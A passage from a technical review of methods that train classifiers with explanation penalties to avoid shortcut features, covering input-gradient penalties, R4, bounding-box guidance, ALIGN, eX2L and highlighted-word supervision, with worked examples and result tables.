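Dropping the shortcut raises the cross-entropy on the training example from 0.018 to 0.313. Even a weak penalty outweighs this increase, since the total loss on this example is lower without the shortcut once $\lambda_1$ exceeds about 0.035. Training can then improve on the second row by raising the core weight to 4, which restores the original confidence. The penalty stays at zero as long as the shortcut weight is zero, whatever the core weight is.

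The last row also shows why the loss does not require large gradients on relevant features. That model uses only the core feature, yet the derivative of its output with respect to that feature is only 0.07 at $(1, 1)$, because the output probability is 0.98, already close to its maximum. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant features but decided against it, because these gradients should often be small far from the decision boundary (where the model switches from one label to another) and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. The loss therefore penalises only reliance on features marked as irrelevant. If the data contain a second shortcut that nobody marked, a model can switch to it without penalty.

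The penalty also puts some pressure on the core weight. The gradient $w_2(1-2p)$ contains $p$, so anything that makes the model less confident lowers the penalty, and shrinking the core weight does this. At $(1, 1)$ the squared gradient rises at a rate of 6.2 per unit of shortcut weight and 0.6 per unit of core weight, so training mainly reduces the shortcut weight but, for a while, also reduces the core weight.

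The effect can be large in a real network. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports the gradients of a network trained with this penalty on digits paired with a decoy. The median gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but that was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. The penalty had made the network less sensitive to the digit as well as the decoy. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the squared gradients on irrelevant parts by the squared gradients on all parts. In the two-feature model this ratio is $9/(1+9) = 0.9$, and shrinking both weights by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

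### Why training needs second derivatives

To lower the penalty, the training procedure has to know how the input gradient will respond to a change in each weight. This requires differentiating twice, first with respect to an input and then with respect to a weight. For the shortcut weight in the example,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_2}\Big[w_2(1-2p)\Big] = (1-2p) - 2\,w_2\,x_2\,p(1-p).$$

Double backpropagation does the same for neural networks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes a first pass that computes the gradient with respect to the inputs, and a second that works back through the result to find how the penalty depends on the weights. That paper avoids the double pass by estimating the penalty from the change in the loss over a small step, and reports that this is considerably more efficient for large networks. However, Younesian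 and colleagues found that the double pass added little extra computation in practice.

Many networks, including those of Ross and colleagues, use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. The function's slope jumps where two pieces meet, so a loss that includes the slope also jumps there. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, analyses these jumps and argues that they cause little trouble in practice because training uses batches of examples.

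The explanation also has to be quick to compute, because training must recompute it for every annotated example as the model changes. When Ross and colleagues timed both methods on a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one image of a digit, and an input gradient took 45 millionths of a second. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 images once would take more than a day with LIME and about three seconds with input gradients.

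### Where the penalty disappears

With two classes, the gradient $w_2(1-2p)$ is zero at the decision boundary, where $p = 0.5$, however large the shortcut weight is. But this is where $p$ is most sensitive to the shortcut. In the example, the slope of $p$ with respect to the shortcut is 0.75 at the boundary and 0.05 at $(1, 1)$.

The general formula shows where this comes from. If $z_k$ is the model's raw score for label $k$, before it turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$, then

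$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log p_k = \sum_k (1 - K p_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}.$$

Every bracket is zero when all labels have probability $1/K$. With ten digits, that happens only when the model rates every digit equally likely. If two digits tie for the highest probability, some penalty usually remains.

In slides for a 2017 conference talk, Ross and colleagues interpret the summed log probability as "distance from total uncertainty". Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, call the resulting penalty "certainty sensitivity". The penalty therefore discourages the model from letting an irrelevant feature affect how certain it is.

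This is less of a weakness than it may seem, because the cross-entropy pushes predictions on training examples away from 0.5, and the penalty grows as they move. The obvious alternative is an older method called double backpropagation, which penalises the gradient of the cross-entropy itself. At $(1, 1)$ the square of that gradient on the shortcut is only 0.003, because the model already has the right answer and a small change in the shortcut hardly alters the loss. The summed version gives 8.4 at the same point, so it still penalises the shortcut on confident, correct training examples, where the shortcut contributes to the prediction.

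### Setting the strength without clean data

Developers normally choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on a validation set, data they hold back for this purpose. If the validation set also contains the shortcut, this procedure may well favour a weak penalty or none, because relying on the shortcut raises accuracy on that set.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the gradient penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy at the start of training. In their tests, values in this range also gave the highest accuracy on shifted data, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. They used $\lambda_1 = 1000$ in most experiments. A much larger value made the cross-entropy negligible by comparison, and the model did no better than guessing. This fits the formula, since a model can always avoid the penalty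 by giving every class about the same probability on every input.

The rule is practical because it does not require shortcut-free data. But the evidence for it comes from shortcuts the researchers deliberately added, and a well-chosen penalty strength may still improve accuracy only slightly. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) chose strengths using data in which the shortcut was random, an advantage most developers lack. Even then, losses that constrain attributions raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

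### Three datasets with a known wrong answer

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on datasets that a network could classify in more than one way. They always used a small network with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units.

Toy Color consists of 5 × 5 pixel images in which each pixel has one of four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all have the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. A network can therefore classify every image correctly by checking only the corners or only the top row. Without intervention, the network learned the corner rule whatever its starting weights. When the researchers masked the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

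This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset. When every training batch included annotated images, 50 were enough, or about 0.2%. With intermediate numbers of annotations or penalty strengths, the network learned a mixture of the two rules.

Both rules hold equally well in the test images, so neither is a shortcut in the usual sense. The experiment shows that the penalty can steer a network to a rule that ordinary training never found. So few annotations may not be enough on other data. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) found that the accuracy of networks trained with this penalty fell quickly as the share of masked images in a digit task was reduced.

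Masks can also reduce the amount of training data a model needs. When the researchers masked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images instead of almost 10,000. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy on small datasets. The researchers suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, because three pixels can have different colours in 24 ways while four corners can match in only four. Training a model to avoid a shortcut may therefore take more data than letting it use the shortcut.

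Decoy MNIST is closer to a case of distribution shift. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which the network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing. The researchers added a grey square, four pixels wide, to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's brightness was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 had a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade was random. Training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. After the researchers masked the squares and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level the same network reached on ordinary MNIST.

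Others have since repeated the experiment with somewhat weaker results. Ghitu and colleagues report that the penalty raised average accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 63.9% to 92.2%, and accuracy on the worst group of images from 22.4% to 85.4%. Heo and colleagues made the task harder by giving the decoy half of the image, swapping the positions of decoy and digit at random, and testing with decoys that pointed to a wrong digit. Ordinary training reached 15.1% accuracy, little better than guessing, and the penalty raised this to 72.5%. Combining the penalty with another kind of training raised accuracy to 96.9%, which shows that the digits themselves were not the obstacle.

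The third dataset, Iris-Cancer, is a table. The researchers took 50 tumours from each of the two classes in a breast cancer dataset and added four flower measurements to each row. The measurements came from Iris, a dataset of iris species, and each tumour class was paired with a different species. The network averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random splits into training and test data, but only 81% without the flower measurements in the test data. With a mask over the four flower columns during training, accuracy was almost exactly the same whether or not the test data included them.

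Input gradients showed that the network relied on the flower data, but LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the cancer data. The researchers think continuous measurements like these may be an especially bad case for LIME, which works best when it can hide a few meaningful chunks of an input.

These experiments show that the penalty can change which features a network uses, but they do not compare it with simpler remedies. In practice, someone who knew that four columns described flowers would delete them, and a grey square in a corner is easy to paint over.

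### Looking for another explanation when there is no mask

All of this assumes that someone can say which features are irrelevant. For cases where nobody can, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure they call "find-another-explanation". It uses the same loss but takes the masks from earlier models:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, without a mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on the whole training set, and mark every gradient that is at least a certain fraction of the largest. The researchers often used 0.67, which marked 2–5% of them.
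3. Train a new model with these marks as the mask, so that it has to avoid the features the first model used most.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

On Toy Color, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third, with both rules blocked, had noisy explanations and did no better than guessing, as one would expect. But the researchers had to raise $\lambda_1$ from a thousand to a million to get this result, so they caution that the penalty itself may partly explain the low accuracy.

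On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the ordinary baseline, though the last one sometimes began using the grey squares again. On Iris-Cancer, the later models had smaller gradients on the flower measurements and did better on test data that lacked those measurements. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most important words changed from one model to the next. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

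The procedure produces several candidate models, and an expert has to choose among them. Accuracy on familiar data is little help and may even mislead, since on Iris-Cancer the models that generalised better had lower training accuracy than the first. Ross and colleagues knew which models were better because they had built the shifted test sets. They suggest that the expert could concentrate on examples where the models disagree, which can work if the shortcut sometimes fails in the available data. It would not work on Toy Color, because no image satisfies one rule and breaks the other, so two accurate models never disagree. The expert would have to rely on the explanations alone in that case.

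The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the right model is among the candidates. The 2017 paper states that once accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing, the procedure has covered the space of possible models. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, says only that it "may have" done so, and gives a counterexample. Suppose every example has two features, both positive in one class and both negative in the other, so that either feature is enough to separate the classes. The first network tends to draw a diagonal boundary that uses both features, so the mask covers both after a single round. The next model then gets a general penalty on all its gradients, which doesn't push it towards a different solution.

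Ross's solution is to train the models together and penalise each pair for having similar gradients. If $v$ and $w$ are the input gradients of two models on the same example, the penalty is their squared cosine similarity,

$$\cos^2(v, w) = \frac{(v^\top w)^2}{(v^\top v)(w^\top w)},$$

which is 0 when the gradients are at right angles and 1 when they are parallel. In the counterexample this produced the two desired models, one for each feature. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018) develops the method further, but it assumes that the developer knows in advance how many different rules there are.

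*Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) points out that gradients at right angles do not always mean different reasons. The problem arises when the inputs mix the underlying causes. Suppose there are two causes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the model receives $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $x_2 = z_2$. A rule that depends only on $z_2$ has a gradient in the direction $(0, 1)$, and a rule that depends only on $z_1$, which equals $x_1 - x_2$, has a gradient in the direction $(1, -1)$. Their squared cosine similarity is 0.5, so the penalty would discourage this pair of models even though each uses a different cause. Pixels typically mix causes, since the same pixel can depend on the object, the lighting and the camera.

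### The limits of a local penalty

Input gradients are zero wherever the output is flat, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The gradients are hard to interpret, and the masks hard to draw, when individual features mean nothing to people, as with pixels or the numbers that represent a word inside a language model. Gradients are also first-order approximations, so they only describe how a model responds to very small changes in its input.

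The penalty acts on the model's slope only at the training examples, so it can miss a shortcut that the model relies on. Suppose a shortcut $s$ is always 0 or 1 in training, and the model's raw score is $6(3s^2 - 2s^3) - 3$. The slope of this score is $36s(1-s)$, which is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty on the shortcut is zero for every training example. But the model depends completely on the shortcut, and changing $s$ from 0 to 1 moves its output from 0.05 to 0.95.

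Weight decay makes such solutions less likely, since a function that turns so sharply between flat stretches generally needs large weights. Heo and colleagues showed this on a two-dimensional dataset with one irrelevant feature. Without weight decay, the gradient penalty gave the boundary the right direction at every training point but let it curve in between, so predictions still varied with the irrelevant feature. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. The third term of the loss is therefore partly responsible for reducing the model's reliance on the irrelevant feature. However, weight decay treats all features alike and also makes it harder to learn a complicated core feature, an objection that Ghitu and colleagues also raise.

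The experiments also depended on knowing where the shortcut was. The grey squares and the flower columns were separate from the core features, so a mask could cover them alone. A mask can also cover just a blurred background if someone can outline the object, but traces of image compression run through the object too. In patients' records, the shortcut may be spread over several columns. A developer could mask the asthma column in the pneumonia data, but if the records also listed inhaler prescriptions, a model could learn much the same rule from those. Similar penalties have since done poorly on X-rays, where the researchers had not designed the rest of the image to be easy.

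## What have later methods supervised, and how do they do on shifted data?

Most later methods keep the form of Ross and colleagues' loss, with one term for the answers and another for the reasons, but measure the reasons differently. The first changes were to the attribution. In 2020 Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition, which splits the signal in each layer of a network into the part that comes from a chosen group of features and the part that comes from everything else. Their loss can therefore penalise the contribution of a whole patch instead of the slope at each pixel. In 2021 Erion and colleagues used expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines $x'$ from the training data $D$ instead of relying on one:

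$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a random position on the line between the baseline and the input. Ghitu and colleagues list other variants that use LIME or influence functions, which trace a prediction to the training examples that influenced it.

### Which attribution, layer and loss work best

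These papers used different networks and datasets, which made it hard to tell which choices mattered. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared the options on two standard photograph collections, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. The masks were bounding boxes, rectangles around each object, which are much quicker to draw than exact outlines.

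They tested input gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, and the built-in explanations of B-cos networks. Grad-CAM works on a late layer of an image network, where each channel gives a coarse map of where some pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive values. B-cos networks are designed so that each output can be split exactly into contributions from the pixels.

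They combined these with four losses. For an image with $N$ positions, let $M$ be 1 inside the box and 0 outside it, $A^+$ be the positive attributions, and $\hat A$ be the attributions divided by their largest absolute value.

- The L1 loss, $\frac{1}{N}\sum |M - \hat A^+|$, asks for high attributions everywhere in the box and none outside it.
- The cross-entropy loss, $-\frac{1}{\sum M}\sum M \log \hat A^+$, asks for high attributions in the box and ignores the rest of the image.
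- The generalised version of Ross and colleagues' penalty, $\sum (1-M)\hat A^2$, only discourages attributions outside the box.
- The energy loss, $-\sum M A^+ / \sum A^+$, maximises the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box.

The differences matter because a box contains some background. Suppose an image has ten positions, the box covers four, and the bird fills two of those. A model that uses only the bird has the best possible energy loss, but its L1 loss is 0.2. The L1 loss would fall to zero if the model also used the two background positions in the box, so training with this loss encourages it to use some of the background. The energy loss doesn't depend on which positions in the box the model uses. Like Younesian and colleagues' ratio, the energy loss also doesn't improve when every attribution shrinks by the same factor.

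Rao and colleagues found that the energy loss gave the best trade-off between accuracy and the share of attribution in the box, while the L1 loss gave the best trade-off between accuracy and IoU, the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. Each loss optimises something close to the measure it did best on. B-cos explanations did best at the level of input pixels. With the energy loss, a B-cos network put 71.7% of its positive attribution in the boxes at an F1 score of 79.4%, where F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds. The best ordinary network reached 55.8% at an F1 score of 69.0%. At the final layer, guidance improved localisation for every type of network. Guiding a B-cos network at a middle layer gave almost the same pixel-level results as guiding it at the input, and made training 1.7 times as fast.

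F1 generally fell as focus improved, although a few networks became both more accurate and better focused. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the surroundings still helped to identify the objects, but guidance discouraged the networks from using those surroundings.

The researchers tested the method under distribution shift on Waterbirds-100, a version of the bird task in which bird and background always match in training but only half the time in testing. They used boxes for a random 1% of the training images. They also reversed the task, asking the network to classify the background and treating the area outside the box as relevant. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group of images the model handles worst, here waterbirds on land.

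| Training | Birds, worst group | Birds, overall | Backgrounds, worst group | Backgrounds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |

Guidance helped in both directions, so developers can use it to steer a network towards whichever feature they choose. A few boxes made the network rely less on the background, but they did not come close to solving the problem, since 56.1% is not much better than guessing between two kinds of bird.

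Even a few annotations, or rough ones, could improve the explanation scores. On PASCAL VOC, boxes on only 25 images raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 dropped by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images did about as well as boxes on all of them. Enlarging the boxes by 50% hardly affected results with the energy loss but clearly worsened those with the L1 loss, as the example with ten positions would suggest. All these comparisons used photographs like those in training, so they don't show how many boxes a model needs, or how carefully they must be drawn, for it to stay accurate after a shift.

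### Penalising the gradient around each example

A loss that uses any of these attributions still measures them only at the training examples, and a gradient that is small at one point may be large nearby. In the previous section's example, the slope on the shortcut, $36s(1-s)$, was zero at $s = 0$, but it is 3.2 at $s = 0.1$ and 9 at $s = 0.5$. The gradients of deep networks change quickly enough for this to matter in practice.

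Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the worst gradient in a neighbourhood of each example. Their method is called R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons":

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 on irrelevant features, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\xi$ is a change of size at most $\epsilon$. Since the mask also multiplies $\xi$, the search only varies irrelevant features. If training keeps this maximum below $\delta$, then changing the irrelevant features by up to $\epsilon$ moves the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. (Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound by assuming that a limit on the gradient also limits how fast the gradient changes. That is not true in general, but the simpler bound doesn't need it.)

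Finding the exact maximum is intractable for a large network, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 tracks the lowest and highest value that every quantity in the network could take, which gives a guaranteed upper limit that is often too high. For images, all three formulas measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example. A model with a steep but constant slope on the shortcut would incur no penalty under that measure alone, so the gradient at the example must stay small too.

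The researchers compared these variants with ordinary training, with Ross and colleagues' penalty, and with two other alternatives. One replaces the gradient in that penalty with SmoothGrad. The other adds Heo and colleagues' method, which limits how much the output can change when irrelevant features vary. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Decoy IMDB | ISIC | Plant |
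|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| SmoothGrad penalty | 85.3% | 70.8% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
| Gradient penalty and output limits | 88.1% | 70.1% | – | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | – | 71.5% | 82.3% |

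Decoy DERM consists of skin images with a coloured patch in the corner. In Decoy IMDB, every positive film review in the training set begins with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contains one of the two words at random. An ordinary model relied almost entirely on these words. Small numerical changes make no sense for text, so the R4 variants swap one shortcut word for the other.

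The ISIC and Plant datasets contain naturally occurring shortcuts. About half of the benign skin lesions in ISIC appear beside colourful patches, and networks trained on Plant tend to use the substance around the leaf.

SmoothGrad made little difference, which suggests that a less noisy attribution is not enough. An average over nearby points can hide a steep slope that a maximum would reveal. R4 did better, and on every dataset one of its variants had the highest worst-group accuracy. But the best variant differed between datasets, and some results were unstable. For example, Rand-R4's 66.5% on Plant has a standard deviation of 29 points. Cert-R4 has no results for the text task, and its accuracy dropped quickly when the number of layers in the network changed.

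A penalty can also raise worst-group accuracy for a bad reason, as happened on ISIC. Ross and colleagues' penalty raised it from 51.7% to 63.0%, but average accuracy across the groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as the patches. Cert-R4 avoided the drop in average accuracy, reaching 85.4%.

Weight decay complicates the comparison further. In the digit experiment where the older penalty did worse with fewer masks, the researchers had also reduced weight decay in proportion. When they kept it fixed, the older methods scored about the same however many images had masks, but changing the weight decay changed their scores a lot. They suspect that in many earlier methods weight decay either accounts for most of the performance or is necessary for it. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on the digits, and its accuracy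 collapsed only when no images had masks.

### Which mistakes in a mask do harm

Ghitu and colleagues also damaged the masks on purpose. Enlarging a mask did the most harm. Shifting it so that it only partly covered the shortcut also did harm, but shrinking it had little effect. They conclude that developers should prioritize the quality of masks over their number.

This is consistent with Rao and colleagues' finding that enlarging their boxes by half had no ill effect under the energy loss, because their boxes mark what is relevant, while Ghitu and colleagues' masks mark what is irrelevant. Enlarging a box around the bird exempts some background from the penalty, much as shrinking a mask over the background does, whereas enlarging the mask penalises parts of the bird. Both results suggest that annotators should leave a pixel unpenalised when in doubt.

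*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that poor masks do harm. It compares three idealised models, which use the whole image, every relevant feature, or only some of the relevant features. If only the background changes between training and testing, the whole-image model's predictions can change, while the other two models' predictions stay the same. On familiar data, though, the model that uses only some relevant features can do worse than the one that uses all of them, because it has less information. A mask that covers too much can therefore hurt performance when the background changes, and one that covers too little can hurt it on familiar data.

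The mathematics behind the first half of the argument is simple. If labels and predictions lie between $-1$ and $1$, then for an image $x_S$ and a copy $x_T$ with a new background,

$$\big|(f(x_T) - y)^2 - (f(x_S) - y)^2\big| \le 4\,\big|f(x_T) - f(x_S)\big|.$$

If a model's prediction for each image stays the same, so does its error. Hong and colleagues instead state the bound for average predictions, which makes it false. Suppose the right answer is always 0, and a model predicts 0 on the old data but $1$ and $-1$ equally often on the new data. Its average prediction is unchanged, yet its squared error rises from 0 to 1. Their argument holds only if the bound compares predictions image by image.

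Their experiments test masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general program that outlines objects without information about the task. It sometimes outlines a dog's surroundings instead of the dog. On four photograph collections, guiding training with SAM masks lowered accuracy on familiar data by 0.1 to 2.7 points compared with using no mask guidance. These figures support the researchers' original argument better than their description of the masks as an improvement. On wildlife photographs from four camera locations, SAM masks helped at two and hurt at the other two.

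### Learning the mask during training

Hong and colleagues' own method, ALIGN, needs no annotated masks. It trains a second, small network, the masker, to produce a mask $M(x)$ with values between 0 and 1, where high values mean "relevant". After a warm-up in which only the classifier learns, the two networks take turns:

1. With the classifier fixed, the masker learns to make $f_y(x \odot M) - f_y(x \odot (1 - M))$ as close to 1 as possible, where $f_y$ is the probability of the correct label. The classifier should be confident when it sees only the marked region and unsure when it sees only the rest. Extra terms keep the mask small and smooth.
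2. With the masker fixed, the classifier learns from the loss $L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_3\,\text{BCE}(\Phi_y(x), M(x)) + \lambda_4 L_{\text{reg}}$. Here $\Phi_y$ is its Grad-CAM map, and BCE is a cross-entropy that measures how far the map differs from the mask. The last term asks for consistent predictions and explanations when the method blends two images of the same class.

Because the masker learns what is relevant from the classifier, this method can reinforce a shortcut. If the classifier recognises wolves by the snow, a mask over the snow satisfies the first step, and the second step then trains the classifier to keep relying on it. The preference for small, smooth masks may favour compact objects over backgrounds, but nothing in the loss identifies the shortcut.

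The researchers tested ALIGN under distribution shift on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs of the same five kinds of object. They trained on one collection and tested on each of the others, which gives twelve pairs. ALIGN had the highest accuracy in eight pairs but did worse than ordinary training in the other four. Its average accuracy across all twelve pairs was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training.

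Without mask guidance, ALIGN scores the same on familiar data as DRE, an earlier method whose blending idea it borrows, so comparing the two gives a rough estimate of what the masks add. The largest gain was for models trained on LabelMe and tested on VOC photographs, where accuracy rose from 58.5% with DRE to 73.6% with ALIGN. For models trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 65.8%. The average gain was under two points, which is weak evidence that the masks reliably find the core features when individual results vary this much in both directions.

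Hong and colleagues also claim in their abstract to get better out-of-distribution results on Terra Incognita, the collection of wildlife photographs, but the experiments they report on it train and test at the same location. ALIGN beat ordinary training at three of the four locations (at one, by 83.6% to 77.9%) and lost at the fourth, by 72.5% to 76.4%.

Masks can also come from language. A vision-language model, which links images with text, can highlight the region that matches a word such as "bird". Rao and colleagues mention earlier work that guided models with language, and report that a few coarse boxes can be similarly effective.

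### Labelling the shortcut instead of drawing it

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, avoid ALIGN's circularity by telling the system what the shortcut is. Each training image needs a second label for the shortcut, such as "water background", though nobody has to mark where it is. One network learns the class and another learns the shortcut, while the loss penalises similarity between their Grad-CAM maps $H_y$ and $H_c$:

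$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{shortcut}} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\, S(H_y, H_c).$$

The method treats the gradients inside Grad-CAM as constants, so it doesn't need second derivatives. Training still takes about twice as long because the method runs two networks.

Medina and colleagues compared eX2L with DANN, which trains a network so that its internal features don't reveal which environment an image came from, and GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group. The table shows worst-group accuracy on five tasks. Spawrious contains computer-generated pictures of dog breeds against backgrounds that change at test time, and the CelebA task is to recognise blond hair when most blond people in the data are women. The eX2L results are for the version that measures similarity by mean absolute error.

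| Training | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 25.1% | 84.1% | 54.9% | 39.6% |
| DANN | 85.4% | 66.4% | 87.6% | 55.4% | 80.9% |
| GroupDRO | 86.0% | 63.8% | 90.3% | 54.4% | 84.1% |
| eX2L | 87.5% | 67.6% | 88.1% | 66.3% | 82.6% |

The explanations probably contributed little to the large gains over ordinary training on Waterbirds and the coloured digits. The researchers also sampled training images so that every combination of class and shortcut appeared equally often, which removes most of the reason to learn the shortcut. In preliminary runs with the same penalty but ordinary sampling, worst-group accuracy was 53.4% instead of 85.7% on the Waterbirds validation set, and 5.4% instead of 66.4% on the digits. They did not report results for balanced sampling without the penalty. GroupDRO, which also used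 balanced sampling, came close to eX2L on both tasks. The shortcut in the digits task is the colour of the digit itself, so the two maps can't separate colour from shape by location.

The hard Spawrious task is better evidence for the penalty. Each breed appears with only two backgrounds in training, so sampling the existing combinations equally leaves the correlation in place. GroupDRO did no better than ordinary training there, and eX2L did 11 points better. But the standard deviation over three runs was 8.7 points, and the four other similarity measures tested gave between 38.0% and 64.3%. A developer would need a way to choose the right measure before seeing the new data.

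Separating the maps can backfire on CelebA, where hair helps to identify both blondness and gender. The penalty can therefore push the network away from the region it needs. Medina and colleagues suggest softer similarity measures for such cases, and one matched GroupDRO's 84.1%.

### Highlighted words

In text, the annotation usually consists of words that people highlighted as the reason for a label. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, studied training with such highlights on two main tasks. One was to tell positive from negative reviews. The other was natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their loss is

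$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,\Phi(\hat r, r), \qquad \text{for example}\quad \Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |\hat r_t - r_t|,$$

where $r_t$ is 1 if people highlighted word $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat r_t$ is the model's attribution for that word. Unlike Ross and colleagues' penalty, this loss also asks for high attributions on the relevant words. The researchers tried six versions of $\Phi$. The loosest requires only that highlighted words rank above the others.

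They tested the resulting models in three ways besides ordinary accuracy:

- Unseen datasets pose the same task with text from another source. A model that learned from short film reviews, for example, had to judge restaurant reviews.
- Contrast sets contain test examples that people have edited slightly to change their meaning, such as "big dog" to "small dog". Contrast consistency is the share of examples for which the model gets the original and all its edited versions right.
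- Functional tests use sentences built from templates to check one ability at a time, such as handling negation or typing errors.

The table gives results for the mean absolute error above, with three kinds of attribution: the input gradient times the input, the attention weights of the final layer, and scores from UNIREX, a trained explainer. It reports F1 for the inference datasets e-SNLI and MNLI, and accuracy or contrast consistency in the other rows.

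| Test | No highlights | Gradient × input | Attention | UNIREX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (familiar) | 94.2% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| Amazon products | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| Yelp restaurants | 92.1% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 92.1% |
| Long film reviews | 89.8% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 94.5% |
| e-SNLI (familiar) | 76.2% | 78.8% | 76.9% | 73.3% |
| MNLI | 46.2% | 52.4% | 50.3% | 44.2% |
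| Film review contrast sets, consistency | 73.9% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| Inference contrast sets, consistency | 16.8% | 17.5% | 18.0% | 16.5% |

On familiar data, no version was significantly better than training without highlights. The gains on unseen data were small for product and restaurant reviews and larger for long film reviews and MNLI, where the best version reached 55.3%. A developer who looked only at the familiar test set would have missed these gains. However, each figure is an average of three runs, and on long film reviews the score of the model trained without highlights had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which is larger than the gain there. On the inference contrast sets, consistency barely changed. The models got somewhat more of the edited sentences right but still seldom answered an original and all its variants correctly.

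UNIREX did worse, especially with some other versions of $\Phi$. Joshi and colleagues suggest this was because they had not trained it for faithfulness. Such an explainer can learn to highlight the right words while the classifier keeps using others. On the functional tests, supervising the gradient lowered the average failure rate, supervising UNIREX raised it, and supervising attention gave mixed results.

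The researchers also tried ready-made lists of sentiment words, marking those words as relevant wherever they appeared, so annotators didn't have to read every example. With gradient attributions, this raised accuracy on long film reviews to 95.8% and consistency on the contrast sets to 83.5%, both slightly higher than with individual highlights. The lists did less well on the functional tests.

Crowd workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a review, 110 seconds to highlight the reasons for an existing label, and 263 seconds to do both. Joshi and colleagues estimate that, starting from 1,000 labelled reviews, 30 minutes of highlighting (16 reviews) improved accuracy on unseen datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling (615 reviews).

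Sixteen highlights seem unlikely to carry so much information. Some of the difference may come from the new labels, which seem to have hurt accuracy at first, perhaps because these workers judged reviews differently from the original annotators. On the contrast sets, 30 minutes of highlighting raised consistency only from 71.8% to 72.2%, while 48 hours of labelling raised it to 77.1%. Accuracy on long film reviews was 92.4% with highlights on a random 5% of the training reviews, but 89.8% with highlights on a random half, the same as with none. Ten times as many highlights should not have erased the gains if the content of the highlights had caused them.

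### Removing features inside the model

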